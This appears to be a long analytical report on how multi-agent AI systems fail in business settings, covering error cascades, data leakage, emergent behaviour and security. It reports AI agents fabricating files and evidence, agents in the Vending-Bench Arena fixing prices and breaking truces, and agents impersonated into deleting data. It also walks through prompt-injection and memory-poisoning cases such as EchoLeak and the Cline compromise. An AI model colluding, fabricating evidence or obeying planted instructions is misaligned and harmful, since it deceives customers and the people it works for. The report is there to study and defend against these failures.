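*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and MIT, compared a single agent with four ways of arranging several. It tested 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement, using nine models and six task sets, and gave each arrangement the same tools and a matched computing budget.

| Arrangement | How the agents work | Tasks solved | Trace-level error amplification |
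|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent | Agents work alone, and a program joins their outputs | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | Agents discuss and reach agreement | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Centralised | An orchestrator assigns and checks the work | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator, plus some discussion between agents | 45.2% | 5.1 |

The last column estimates how much extra computation came from failures of coordination, based on the text the agents produced. It does not mean that independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Kim and colleagues also compare the rate of failed tasks with a single agent's, and put this task-level ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3. The averages in the table give about 1.2 for independent agents and roughly 1.0 for the other three arrangements. Once the analysis accounted for other features of coordination,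 the trace-level amplification in the last column did not significantly predict performance.

The experiment therefore supports the more modest conclusion that joining the work of several agents without comparing it makes results worse, and that discussion or an orchestrator roughly makes up the loss. An orchestrator helped most with forgotten information. Agents failed to use a fact established earlier in 8.3% of cases with an orchestrator and 24.1% when they worked independently.

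Parallel agents can also make conflicting assumptions. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two agents preparing figures for the same company. One assumes that the financial year ends in December, and the other assumes March. The agent that combines their results sees figures that disagree, but not the assumptions behind them.

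The type of task mattered more than how the agents were arranged. Several agents with an orchestrator did 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which splits easily into parts. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, every multi-agent arrangement did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Adding agents also tended to reduce performance once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks, so a firm whose agent already does a job fairly well may be better off not adding more.

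The Google results fit with those of Xie and colleagues. An orchestrator can stop its workers' errors from spreading, but it passes its own errors to all of them, so it is a single point of failure for wrong information as well as for outages. It is less clear whether the orchestrator should get the best model. Barrak's results support using a strong planner, but Kim and colleagues found that on web-research tasks, strong workers under a weaker orchestrator did better than weaker workers under a strong one. The best choice probably depends on whether planning or execution is harder.

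### Tests in simulated companies

The most direct evidence about business processes comes from *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, October 2026), a paper by researchers at Microsoft and two universities. They built five small simulated workflows, each with roles, policies, permissions and records, and ran each on ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They analyzed 1,158 runs, including 1,020 in the main tests.

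| Workflow | What went wrong | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Customer compensation | Each agent kept to its own limit, but together they paid a customer more than the company allowed | 47 of 60 runs |
| Incident report | Reviewers adopted a powerful vice-president's false claim that a vendor was to blame | 20.0% of 120 runs, against 1.7% when an intern made the claim |
| Discount request | The final email told the customer the wrong approval or submission status | 38 of 150 runs |
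| Restricted records | Information reached someone who was not entitled to it | 70 of 90 runs |
| Contract review | The job went to a reviewer without the policy evidence it required | 149 of 240 runs |

Four of the five failures occurred with all ten models, and the fifth, falsely blaming the vendor, occurred with six. No model was the safest on all five. The researchers designed the workflows to make these failures possible and visible, so the rates are not estimates of how often they happen in real firms. But the failures do persist in models released long after those in the first taxonomy.

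The discount workflow shows how small changes in meaning at each handoff can add up to an error. In one run, a finance manager said in a meeting that they were inclined to support an 18% discount, which the pricing committee had not approved. A summary left out the lack of committee approval, the customer database recorded the request as reviewed, and the final email told the customer that the discount was approved.

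Wrong information appeared during a handoff in 96 cases, and later steps in the workflow caught it in 60 of them before it reached the customer. A firm that counts only complaints would miss those 60 and would not know how much it depended on the last few checks.

### When agents agree on something false

False consensus arises when several agents settle on the same wrong conclusion and reinforce it. Models that share errors can reach the same wrong conclusion without communicating, which is the problem of correlated votes. Discussion can also produce false consensus, because developers train models to be agreeable to users, and among agents this can become deference to the apparent majority. Each agent that defers makes the majority look larger to the next.

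*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes cases in which agents estimated probabilities for prediction markets. In one, an agent abandoned the right answer after its peers criticised it. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones reported a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. These are selected cases, so they show how errors can spread but not how often this happens.

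Agents may also defer to a single individual who has power over them. In the incident-report test, reviewers opened fewer evidence records when the claim came from the vice-president. Ma and colleagues ran 48 further episodes to separate the effect of the reporter's title from that of their power over the reviewer. The error rate was 25 percentage points higher when the reporter had that power, but the title alone did not raise it. With so few episodes, the effect of power could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

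Blind voting is a simple remedy. Each agent answers before it sees the others' answers, and the system varies the order in which agents speak in any later discussion. This keeps agents from being swayed by the majority, but it doesn't remove errors they share from the start. It also loses some of the benefit of discussion, because an agent that has found a decisive document can't show it to the others before they vote. A firm could have its agents vote blind first, then discuss only the cases where they disagree.

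Reid and colleagues also suggest adding an agent whose role is to dissent, and shortening the conversation history so that repeated majority answers have less influence. But a permanent dissenter can talk a group out of a right answer, and a shortened history may leave out the only correct message.

### Confidential data in handoffs

Handoffs can spread false information, but they can also pass true information to people who should not have it. Suppose a customer tells the mug firm that the 40 mugs in its order are for the opening of a clinic that has not yet been announced. The sales agent includes this in its note to the purchasing agent, which repeats it to the supplier to explain why the order is urgent. Each step helps with the order, but together they reveal the customer's secret to the supplier.

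Reid and colleagues call this context leakage. They attribute it partly to training, which mostly involves conversations with one user, so a model gets little practice tracking who is allowed to know what. They cite a leakage rate of roughly 40% when models summarised meetings with several parties, even when explicitly told to protect privacy. That figure is too old to describe the models firms use now, because it comes from Mireshghallah and colleagues' *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?*, first published in 2023, which tested GPT-4 and its contemporaries.

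In EAIR's restricted-records test, which used recent models, information leaked in 78% of the 90 runs. A relay agent passed a request to a specialist agent with access to the records, then passed the answer back. The specialist could have asked what the requester was allowed to see, but never did. The relay forwarded 70 of the specialist's 73 disclosures. In the 30 runs about personnel files, the agents never revealed anyone's pay but revealed performance ratings in 21. The models may have been withholding what people usually regard as secret, without checking the requester's permissions.

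Ma and colleagues then changed the workflow to pass along the requester's permissions with each request. In 20 new runs with one model, nothing leaked and the requester still got an answer each time. Twenty runs without a leak are compatible with a true leakage rate as high as 14%, but the improvement is still large.

A firm can also give each customer's job its own context window, or pass on only the data that the next agent needs. It can also give agents placeholders, such as a label in place of a name and address. Separate software replaces the placeholder with the real value at the last moment if the recipient has permission. The agents then can't leak the real value, but they also can't notice when it is wrong, such as an address in a country the courier doesn't serve.

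### Handoffs in fixed fields

Reid and colleagues consider structured handoffs one of the most effective ways to keep errors from spreading. The sending agent fills in a form with fixed fields instead of writing a paragraph, and ordinary software checks the form before the next agent acts on it.

In one example, a contractor asks a company's chatbot for a trip to a conference in Sydney the following week, with two nights in a hotel near the venue. The chatbot can look up the conference dates and venue, then passes the request to a booking agent. If it passes the request as plain text, the message is accurate but leaves out the departure airport and class of travel. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, which is usually true, and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport.

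On a form, the fields for the departure airport and cabin class are empty, so the booking agent has the chatbot ask the contractor and books nothing until the answers arrive.

The form makes missing information visible as an empty field, but it doesn't verify the answers. If the chatbot had guessed the wrong airport, the form would have been complete and the flight still wrong. Information that has no field can also be lost. If the contractor needed a step-free hotel room and the form had no place for that, the need would be more likely to be left out than if the request were written as a paragraph.

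In EAIR's discount workflow, the status of the decision was wrong in only 2% of the first written summaries but in 29% of the customer database entries. The error most often started in the database's status field. If a field has no option for "favoured by finance but not approved", an agent has to choose something less accurate. Designers therefore need to include options such as "unknown" and "undecided", and perhaps a link to the original text.

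The measured benefit of structured handoffs is uncertain. Barrak compared a simple chain with one that used structured, recorded handoffs, and the structured chain's accuracy ranged from 2 points lower to 36 points higher. The largest gain was for three copies of Claude on the Python questions, from 61% to 98%. But Claude's first answers as planner in the structured chain were already 96% correct before any handoff, while Claude working alone scored 54%. Most of that gain must therefore have come from how the first agent received the question.

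Barrak's structured chains cost two to three times as much as a single model and took around eight to ten times as long.

### Checks against the original task

The final checker needs the customer's own words to close the task verification gap. If the mug firm's checker had compared the print file with the email, it might have noticed that half the mugs needed the old logo. This is a small change, since it adds one document to the checker's input, but someone has to make sure that the original request stays unedited through every handoff.

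The comparison fails when the request is unclear, or when the checker misreads it in the same way the planner did. It also happens only after the agents have finished the job, when the planner's error may have shaped everything and the firm has to pay for the work again. A second comparison right after planning would catch the wrong logo before the worker started, which fits Barrak's finding that many failures began in planning.

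Xie and colleagues tested a more thorough version, which checks claims as they pass between agents. Their software splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of claims already confirmed. It blocks any that contradict the record and sends them back for rewriting. Depending on the setting, it either labels uncertain claims or looks for evidence about them.

| Method | Runs with a usable, uninfected result | Tokens per such result | Time per such result |
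|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 12,749 | 92 seconds |
| Claim checks, fastest setting | 88% | 21,227 | 150 seconds |
| Claim checks, balanced setting | 91% | 30,844 | 180 seconds |
| Claim checks, strictest setting | 93% | 57,610 | 218 seconds |

The fastest setting gives most of the benefit. The strictest adds another five points but uses almost three times as many tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write and that providers charge for. When the researchers left detection on but switched off blocking, only 3% of runs avoided infection, about the same as with no protection.

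The results were less consistent in one framework, LangGraph, where the fastest setting kept only 58% of runs clean when the false claim was presented as company policy. The evidence checks also relied on a knowledge base that the researchers had built. A firm would have to build its own and keep it correct, because a false entry marked as confirmed would cause the checks to block true claims.

### Reviewing agents

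A reviewing agent can reject work before it moves on. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues at the software company Isotopes AI describe a system of more than 50 agents in which specialised critics can veto plans, code and results. The critics judge the work by criteria set in advance, and the agents that produced it cannot declare it finished. The company reports that in an evaluation of 522 production sessions, the system intercepted over 90% of errors before users saw them, with an overhead of 38.6%.

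This is rare evidence from real use, but it comes from the system's developer. Calculating an interception rate also requires counting the errors that got through, which is hardest for errors that nobody noticed.

Other results are less favourable. Reviewer roles did not stop the planted notice in Xie and colleagues' experiments, and agents that reviewed their own messages usually missed false claims presented as official. A critic can also introduce errors. In Barrak's experiment, Claude as critic corrected a wrong answer in 3.0% of cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 1.9%, so adding a third agent produced a net gain of only about one percentage point.

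A reviewer seems to do better with a specific question and independent evidence. In the EAIR incident workflow, Ma and colleagues added a cross-check of the evidence before anything entered the official record. In 20 new runs, the agents never falsely blamed the vendor and still completed every report. Across all five repaired workflows, the original failure came back in 3 of 100 runs, all in the discount workflow, but a fresh audit of those 100 runs reported 30 other problems. Repairing one failure can therefore leave many others.

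Such repairs also require knowing which handoff to change. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Individual Intelligence* that the longer a cascade runs, the harder it becomes to find the agent that started it.

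## Behaviour that arises from interaction between agents

Tracing a cascade back to the agent that started it works only if some agent made a first mistake, and sometimes none did. Ma and colleagues simulated a compensation workflow in which every agent kept to its own spending limit, but the customer still got more than the company allowed.

### Emergent behaviour and spreading errors

Unlike a spreading error, emergent behaviour does not appear when engineers test each agent alone. The planner that wrote "40 mugs with the new logo" could have misread the email while working alone, and correcting that one instruction would have saved the order. In an emergent failure, each agent may act reasonably on what it knows, so an investigator who checks the messages one at a time may find nothing to correct.

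A famous case from 2011 involved two simple pricing programs. The biologist Michael Eisen, in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, worked out how a textbook had reached that price. One bookseller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, so as to be slightly cheaper. The other set its price at about 1.2706 times the first's, probably because that seller didn't own a copy and would have had to buy one to fill an order. Each full round of updates therefore multiplied the price by

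0.9983 × 1.2706 ≈ 1.268

At that rate, a $100 book passes $23 million in about 52 rounds. Either program would have passed a test against a competitor with a fixed price. The price kept rising because the product of the two multipliers was greater than one, and each seller had chosen only one of them. The all-night exchanges between the two agents in Project Vend may have had a similar cause, with each message a natural reply to the last.

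### Why tests of single agents miss it

A test of a single agent has to keep the agent's environment fixed or replace the other agents with a script. Both approaches leave out the feedback between agents that drove up the book's price.

Interaction can also put an agent in a situation that its testers never tried. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026) simulated businesses run by agents, and many of the businesses went bankrupt. Ordinary coordination failures could push a business into loss, and the pressure to recover the money could then change which tools an agent chose, often for the worse. Someone who tested the same agent in a solvent business might never see this change.

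Agents can be tested together, but there are many possible combinations. The leaderboard for *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs' simulated vending business, lists 63 models, which could form 39,711 groups of three. A firm needs to test only the group it uses. However, that group changes whenever a provider updates a model, and in an open environment the firm doesn't choose the other agents.

A group of agents can also reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, which a test that scores only the outcome would miss. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes a scenario from *Agents of Chaos*, a study of agents with memory and tools, in which two agents correctly rejected an attempt to manipulate them. Both relied on the same sign of identity, which an attacker might have compromised, and they treated their agreement as further confirmation.

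Firms still need to test agents individually, because an agent can also break down on its own, and engineers could mistake this for an effect of the group. In *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), which used an earlier version of the vending simulation, every model broke down in some runs. The models misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in loops of irrelevant messages. These breakdowns had no clear link to when the models' context windows filled up.

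### The list of 93 people

In AI Village, four agents spent four days looking for an invented contact list. The error began with one agent, and the whole group then perpetuated it. The agents, running on o3, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were trying to gather 100 people in San Francisco to celebrate a story they had written. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, Sonnet mistook o3's request to look up the list for an instruction to create a file, and created an empty one named "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93".

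With that name, an empty file looked like a real export whose contents had gone missing. The o3 agent also reported SHA-256 hashes for files that weren't there, according to AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a timeline with an AI-written summary that may contain errors. A hash is a fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, so these reports were further false evidence that somebody had the files.

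Opus eventually tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox, and its version contained only the agents and the project's help desk. Sonnet did much the same but also included three venues it had contacted, and o3 later added some media outlets.

Human corrections did little to stop the search. An organiser wrote that no sign-ups had been lost, and that one agent had probably invented the idea and the others had recorded it in memory.

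That diagnosis fits the way the Village stores memories. Kozobarich explains that after 40 actions an agent decides what to add to its memory file, which it reads at the start of its next session. When the file gets too long, the agent condenses it. A short conclusion, such as "we have 93 contacts", is more likely to survive than the detail that nobody has ever opened the list. After a few rounds of condensing, that detail is gone and the agent treats the conclusion as settled.

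As the search continued, each day added messages and notes that mentioned the list, and these served as evidence for it. A human correction was one more message to weigh against them. Kozobarich describes another Village incident in which agents spent a day looking for a document they had made up. They took the logs of their own search as support for the document's existence and interpreted the human correction as gaslighting.

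Agents sometimes catch such mistakes. *The Best Lack All Conviction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked on its own blog for a comment that was on another agent's blog. It checked all four of its posts, found nothing and announced the discrepancy. It could search four posts completely, whereas an agent looking for a lost mailing list may always have another folder to check.

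Only part of the mailing-list case arose from interaction between the agents. Inventing the list was an ordinary individual error, and AI Digest says that o3 made things up more than the other agents did. But creating a file was a plausible response to an unclear request, and looking for a lost list was sensible for agents whose notes recorded one. The error lasted for days because the agents gave each other reasons to continue.

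### Drift in shared understanding

The list is an example of drift, a gradual change in what a group treats as true or as its goal. Drift can happen without anyone inventing a fact. Kozobarich describes a case in which the Village agents had a tool for asking people to carry out physical tasks, and one agent suggested a scavenger hunt. The hunt needed locations, the locations needed records, and a dashboard would make the records easier to follow. Within five minutes the plan included time capsules buried around the world, environmental sensors and activities across 24 time zones. Each addition made some sense as a response to the one before, but the project had become impossible to carry out.

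Drift can also affect what agents tell outsiders. When some Village agents offered charities an online benefits checker, Heifer International politely refused, probably with an automatic reply. The agents recorded the reply as evidence that their tool was useful. By the end of the campaign, they were telling prospects that the charity's teams were using it to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people. A firm whose agents did this would be making a false advertising claim. Checking each message against the previous one might not reveal how far the claim had moved from the original reply.

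It is hard to predict what a group of agents will remember. Gemini made artwork for the story and emailed one picture to all the agents, but they ignored it, and the artwork never appeared at the event. AI Digest had not worked out why the agents remembered a list that didn't exist but not the real pictures. For a business, this means that agents may not use a correction even if it has been written down.

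### The price floor in Vending-Bench Arena

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location, whereas in Vending-Bench 2 each model runs its machine without competitors. The Arena agents can email, trade with and pay each other, but Andon Labs scores them individually. The July 2026 contest was between OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. According to TechFeed, the agents knew that their rivals were AIs but not which model ran which machine, because they all had human pseudonyms.

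All three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 and promised that everyone would sell out at a profit within a couple of days. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

The agreement was fragile because each agent could gain by undercutting the others, at least until they responded. Suppose customers buy 90 bottles a day and always choose the cheapest machine. At a shared price of $2.15, each agent sells 30 bottles and makes a profit of $19.50. An agent that charges one cent less sells all 90 and makes $57.60. Its rivals then have a reason to undercut it, and if the shared price falls to $1.60, each agent makes only $3. All three are then worse off than under the agreement, while their customers pay less.

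TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports how often each model broke a truce and how much Opus 5 and Sol paid in refunds. The Arena balances below come from TechFeed, and the single-agent balances from Andon Labs.

| Model | Arena balance | Truces broken | Refunds paid over six Arena runs | Balance when run alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About $7,400 | 2 | $655 | $9,619 |
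| Claude Opus 5 | About $7,000 | 11 | $8.54 | $11,182 |
| Kimi K3 | About $3,200 | 1 | Not reported | Not in the top ten |

Opus 5 averaged $11,182 over five runs in which it had no competitors. TechRepublic and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) both report this figure as its result in the competition, which wrongly implies that Opus 5 won and that breaking agreements earned it a record balance. Opus 5 came second to Sol, which broke fewer truces and paid far more in refunds. Sol's refunds averaged about $109 a run, or roughly 1.5% of its final balance, so refusing them would have gained it little.

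TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 at one point identified price-fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. The model later proposed price floors anyway, as well as dividing products between the competitors.

### Earlier and later models

Successive Claude models have not become steadily more or less likely to form cartels. In early 2026, according to the unofficial site Claude World, Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less than previous models. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times in September and rejected it each time.

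GPT-5.5 never accepted an invitation to collude in the five Arena runs that Andon Labs reported in *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* in June. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) relays a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the model won with clean tactics in April. The later GPT-5.6 Sol paid refunds but also tried to fix prices, so fair treatment of customers is a poor guide to how a model will treat competitors.

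The agents in the September contest did not collude, and their balances were higher than those in July. GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094 and Grok 4.7 $7,930. The two contests used different models, so this doesn't show that competing on price is more profitable, but the September agents evidently could make money without a cartel.

### Objections to the Arena results

The Arena's instructions push agents hard towards profit. In the single-agent test, Andon Labs tells models that it will judge them solely on their bank balance, and *Claude Opus 4.6* (Manthorpe, 2026) reports an instruction to do "whatever it takes" to maximise it. The reference page *Andon Labs*, which draws on Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an Arena prompt that threatened less profitable agents with shutdown. An employee with those instructions might cut corners too, but the prompt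 can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 also had to compete for profit and refused to collude.

Nobody enforced the rules either. Agents could report each other to a management address, but every report got the same automatic reply and no action followed. Real cartels risk fines and prison sentences, so the simulation may exaggerate how often agents would collude in practice. It is more realistic for a firm whose staff don't read the reports their agents send.

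The models may also have suspected that they were in a simulation, and Manthorpe reports that Opus 4.6 recognised that it was. This could bias the results in either direction. A model might betray others more readily because it treats the contest as a game meant to entertain an audience, or behave better because it has recognised a safety test.

### Emergent or instructed

The aim of making money came from the prompt, but the idea of fixing prices came from Sol, which proposed it in an ordinary message. Anyone reading the agents' emails could have seen where it began. An engineer could also test a single model for this tendency by sending it a scripted offer from a fictitious competitor. The willingness to collude is therefore a property of the model under the strict definition, as is the habit of lying to suppliers, which models also showed when they ran alone.

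Whether a cartel forms and how long it lasts depend on the agents in the group. In the June runs, *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* found that only Claude Fable 5 started price collusion, while Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to join. Opus 4.8 would not have appeared to collude in a group where no other agent invited it. Reid and colleagues use "colluding" to describe a pattern of behaviour and its effects, without implying human intent, so a firm can have a collusion problem even if no person or agent wanted one.

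Some pricing programs come closer to purely emergent behaviour. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) reports that even simple algorithms can raise prices. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. The programs couldn't exchange messages and had no instructions to cooperate, but they learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to answer a price cut with a temporary price war. Investigators of such a case would find no messages between the programs arranging the prices.

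At other times, behaviour that seems emergent was prompted by a person. In early 2026, agents on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, appeared to found religions and declare hostility to humanity. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used the timing of posts to detect human involvement, since agents left alone post at regular intervals and human prompting disrupts that rhythm. It found that the most widely spread stories were overwhelmingly the work of humans. A firm whose agents behave strangely should probably check first whether a person instructed them to.

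Dramatic results from simulations call for similar caution. Shaastra's *How AI agents societies evolve* describes an experiment by the company Emergence AI in which ten agents lived in each of five virtual worlds. Society broke down in four of the five, but five worlds are too few to tell how much of this was due to the models, the rules or chance.

### Normal accidents and high-reliability organisations

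The American sociologist Charles Perrow made the best-known argument that some systems produce accidents no single fault can explain. *Normal Accidents* (1984) begins with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The main pumps that supplied cooling water to the steam generators stopped, and closed valves blocked the backup supply. A relief valve then opened to reduce the pressure and stuck open. A control-room light showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and operators assumed that it had closed. Believing that the reactor had too much water, they reduced the emergency cooling. Each of these problems was manageable alone, and the operators' decision made sense given what their instruments showed.

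Perrow attributes such accidents to two properties. *Interactive complexity* means that parts of a system affect each other in ways its designers didn't plan and its operators can't easily see. *Tight coupling* means that one step follows another quickly, with little slack and few chances to substitute or pause. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely ruins the others. A dam is fairly simple, though tightly coupled. A nuclear plant has both properties, so Perrow expects serious accidents there eventually. He calls them "normal" because they follow from the system's design, even if they are rare.

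On this view, AI Village was complex but loosely coupled. The agents misled each other in ways nobody had foreseen, but the main loss was a few hours of work. The mug firm's agents share a stock record, which adds complexity, but a parcel still takes a day to arrive, which leaves some slack. The firm would have much less slack if it let its agents reprice the whole catalogue every minute and pay suppliers automatically.

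Perrow also argues that safety devices can make a system less safe, because each one adds new interactions. Tightly coupled systems need central control, so that everyone responds in the same way at once, while complex systems need people on the spot who can improvise. He doubts that one organisation can do both.

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others at Berkeley replied by studying organisations that seemed to run complex and hazardous operations safely: American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station. All had operated for years with few serious accidents. These *high-reliability organisations* trained constantly, had people watch each other's work and rewarded those who reported their own mistakes. They also changed how they made decisions as conditions changed. A carrier has a strict hierarchy, but during flight operations even a junior sailor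 who spots a hazard can stop a landing.

The argument over Perrow's theory remains unsettled. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan examined near-accidents with American nuclear weapons and concluded that the theory explained them better than the opposing view did, partly because organisations had reasons to hide their mistakes. A good safety record may therefore reflect luck or unreported mistakes. In *The Limits of Normal Accident Theory* (1999), Andrew Hopkins objected that Perrow gives no clear way to measure complexity or coupling, so almost any accident can seem to confirm the theory afterwards. Hopkins also argued that the theory applies to only a small class of accidents, since many disasters have familiar causes such as ignored warnings.

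Hopkins's objection also applies to agent-run businesses. Calling a failure emergent can be an excuse for not looking for the missing limit or the unread alert. The Berkeley research is more useful in practice, but it describes people who remember last year's accident and can recognise when something feels wrong. Village agents wrote onboarding guides without pointing newcomers to them, and recorded lessons only to rediscover them later, as Kozobarich observes. High-reliability organisations also employ many people to watch each other, a cost that agent-run businesses are partly meant to avoid.

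### The flash crash of 2010

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 shows what can happen when automated systems interact faster than people can follow. American share prices plunged and then largely recovered within about half an hour. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a joint report by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructs the events.

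At 2:32 p.m., in an already unsettled market, a mutual-fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading firms bought some of the contracts, then began rapidly trading them among themselves. In one 14-second period, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but together bought only about 200 more than they sold.

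The selling program sold faster in response to high volume, which usually means that there are plenty of buyers. Here the volume came largely from the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. As with the booksellers, each program followed a rule that could look sensible on its own, and the trouble came from the programs reacting to each other.

At 2:45:28 p.m., software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover. The pause had interrupted the selling and given buyers time to return, though nothing about the American economy had changed. Agents that negotiate by email would need a much longer pause, since five seconds might pass between two messages.

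Many individual shares kept falling despite the pause in that market, because the firms that normally offered to buy them had withdrawn. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below the securities' values moments earlier, some at a cent or less and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades, but most businesses can't reverse their transactions in this way.

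The cause remains disputed. The exchange's owner objected to the emphasis on the mutual-fund company's sale, which was a small part of the day's trading. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from London, with placing large orders he meant to cancel, and said this had contributed to the crash. He later pleaded guilty to wire fraud and to one count of placing such orders. Even if his orders helped push prices down, they don't explain why the other programs amplified the fall.

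The exchange could stop every program trading the contract because it ran the market. A firm can likewise stop all of its own agents, and Amazon could have suspended both booksellers' listings. If the booksellers had been selling through their own websites, each could have stopped only its own program.

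## Cyberattacks on agent-run systems

Besides accidents like the price increase caused by the booksellers' programs, a business run by agents faces attackers who look for weaknesses, including some that an ordinary business doesn't have.

### Why agents add ways in

The mug firm's sales agent reads any email that arrives, holds credentials for the firm's systems, and sends quotes without asking anyone. The risk comes mainly from combining these three. Without credentials, the agent could write a misleading answer after reading a hostile email but do little else. If it read only the firm's own records, outsiders would struggle to reach it. If it had to ask before every action, a person could refuse the strange ones.

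Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its counterparts in four other countries warn about agents having too much access and acting faster than people can review their actions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

If a firm's agent runs on a model that anyone can rent, an attacker can try messages on the same model in private until one works, then send only that one. Every other firm with a similar agent may be vulnerable to the same message. Human sales clerks also read strangers' emails and hold passwords, and criminals have long tricked them with fake invoices, but an attacker can't test messages on a copy of a clerk first.

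Persistence also helps attackers. If an agent resists 999 out of 1,000 hostile messages and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 1,000 different messages has a 63% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A human clerk would probably report receiving that many odd emails.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection means planting text that an agent will treat as an instruction. It works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it should work on as one stream of text. Developers can label the two and train the model to respect the labels, but the model may still follow an instruction that appears in the material.

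Databases once had a similar weakness, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers can prevent this by sending commands and data to the database separately. The NCSC argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) that language models have no equivalent separation, so firms should limit the harm an injection can do rather than count on a complete fix.

The hostile text may come from the person talking to the agent, or from a document, web page or email that the agent reads while working for somebody else. Researchers call the second kind *indirect* prompt injection. It is the greater worry for a business because the employee or customer who gave the agent its task may have done nothing wrong.

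Researchers at Aim Security found EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their email and files. An outsider could send an employee an email with hidden instructions, which the employee didn't need to open. If the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and send confidential material to an outside server. The email also got past Microsoft's filter for such messages.

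Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it on its own servers before Aim Security published its findings in June 2025, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers. EchoLeak shows that such an attack was possible in a widely used product, but it has no known victims.

In February 2026, an attacker published an altered version of Cline, an AI coding tool, that also installed the open-source agent framework OpenClaw on users' computers. Cline had used an agent to sort bug reports, which anyone could submit. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that someone could use text in a report to take over the agent and reach the credentials Cline used to publish its software. After Khan went public, Cline removed the agent but failed to cancel one of the exposed credentials, which the attacker used to publish the altered version.

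The altered version was available for about eight hours, and users downloaded it roughly 4,000 times. OpenClaw isn't malicious, so the damage was small compared with what the same access allowed. Cline withdrew the version, cancelled the credential and changed how it publishes software. The injection was only the first step, and correctly cancelling the credential would have stopped the attack even after the injection had succeeded.

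### False claims of authority

An attacker may not need to hide anything if the agent mistakes them for someone in charge. Customers deceived Andon Labs' vending agents this way by copying an employee's profile to ask for $5 MacBooks, and the newsroom shop gave away its stock under similar pressure.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) tested impersonation on agents with email, files and control of a computer. When a researcher copied the owner's display name in a chat where the agent already knew the owner, the agent noticed that the underlying account was different. But in a new private chat under the same name, the agent accepted the researcher as its owner, then deleted its own stored files and handed over administrative control.

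The harm was limited to the experiment. As with the vending agents, the fix is to have software check the account, but this doesn't help if an attacker has the real owner's password or has tricked the owner into making the request.

### Corrupted memory

An injected instruction usually loses its effect when the task ends. But if the agent saves it to memory, it can influence decisions weeks later, when no one would connect them with the original web page or email.

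In February 2026 Microsoft's security researchers reported that ordinary companies were trying to plant instructions in the memory of AI assistants. Some websites had a button that offered to summarise the page with AI, but the request it sent also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days the researchers found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries.

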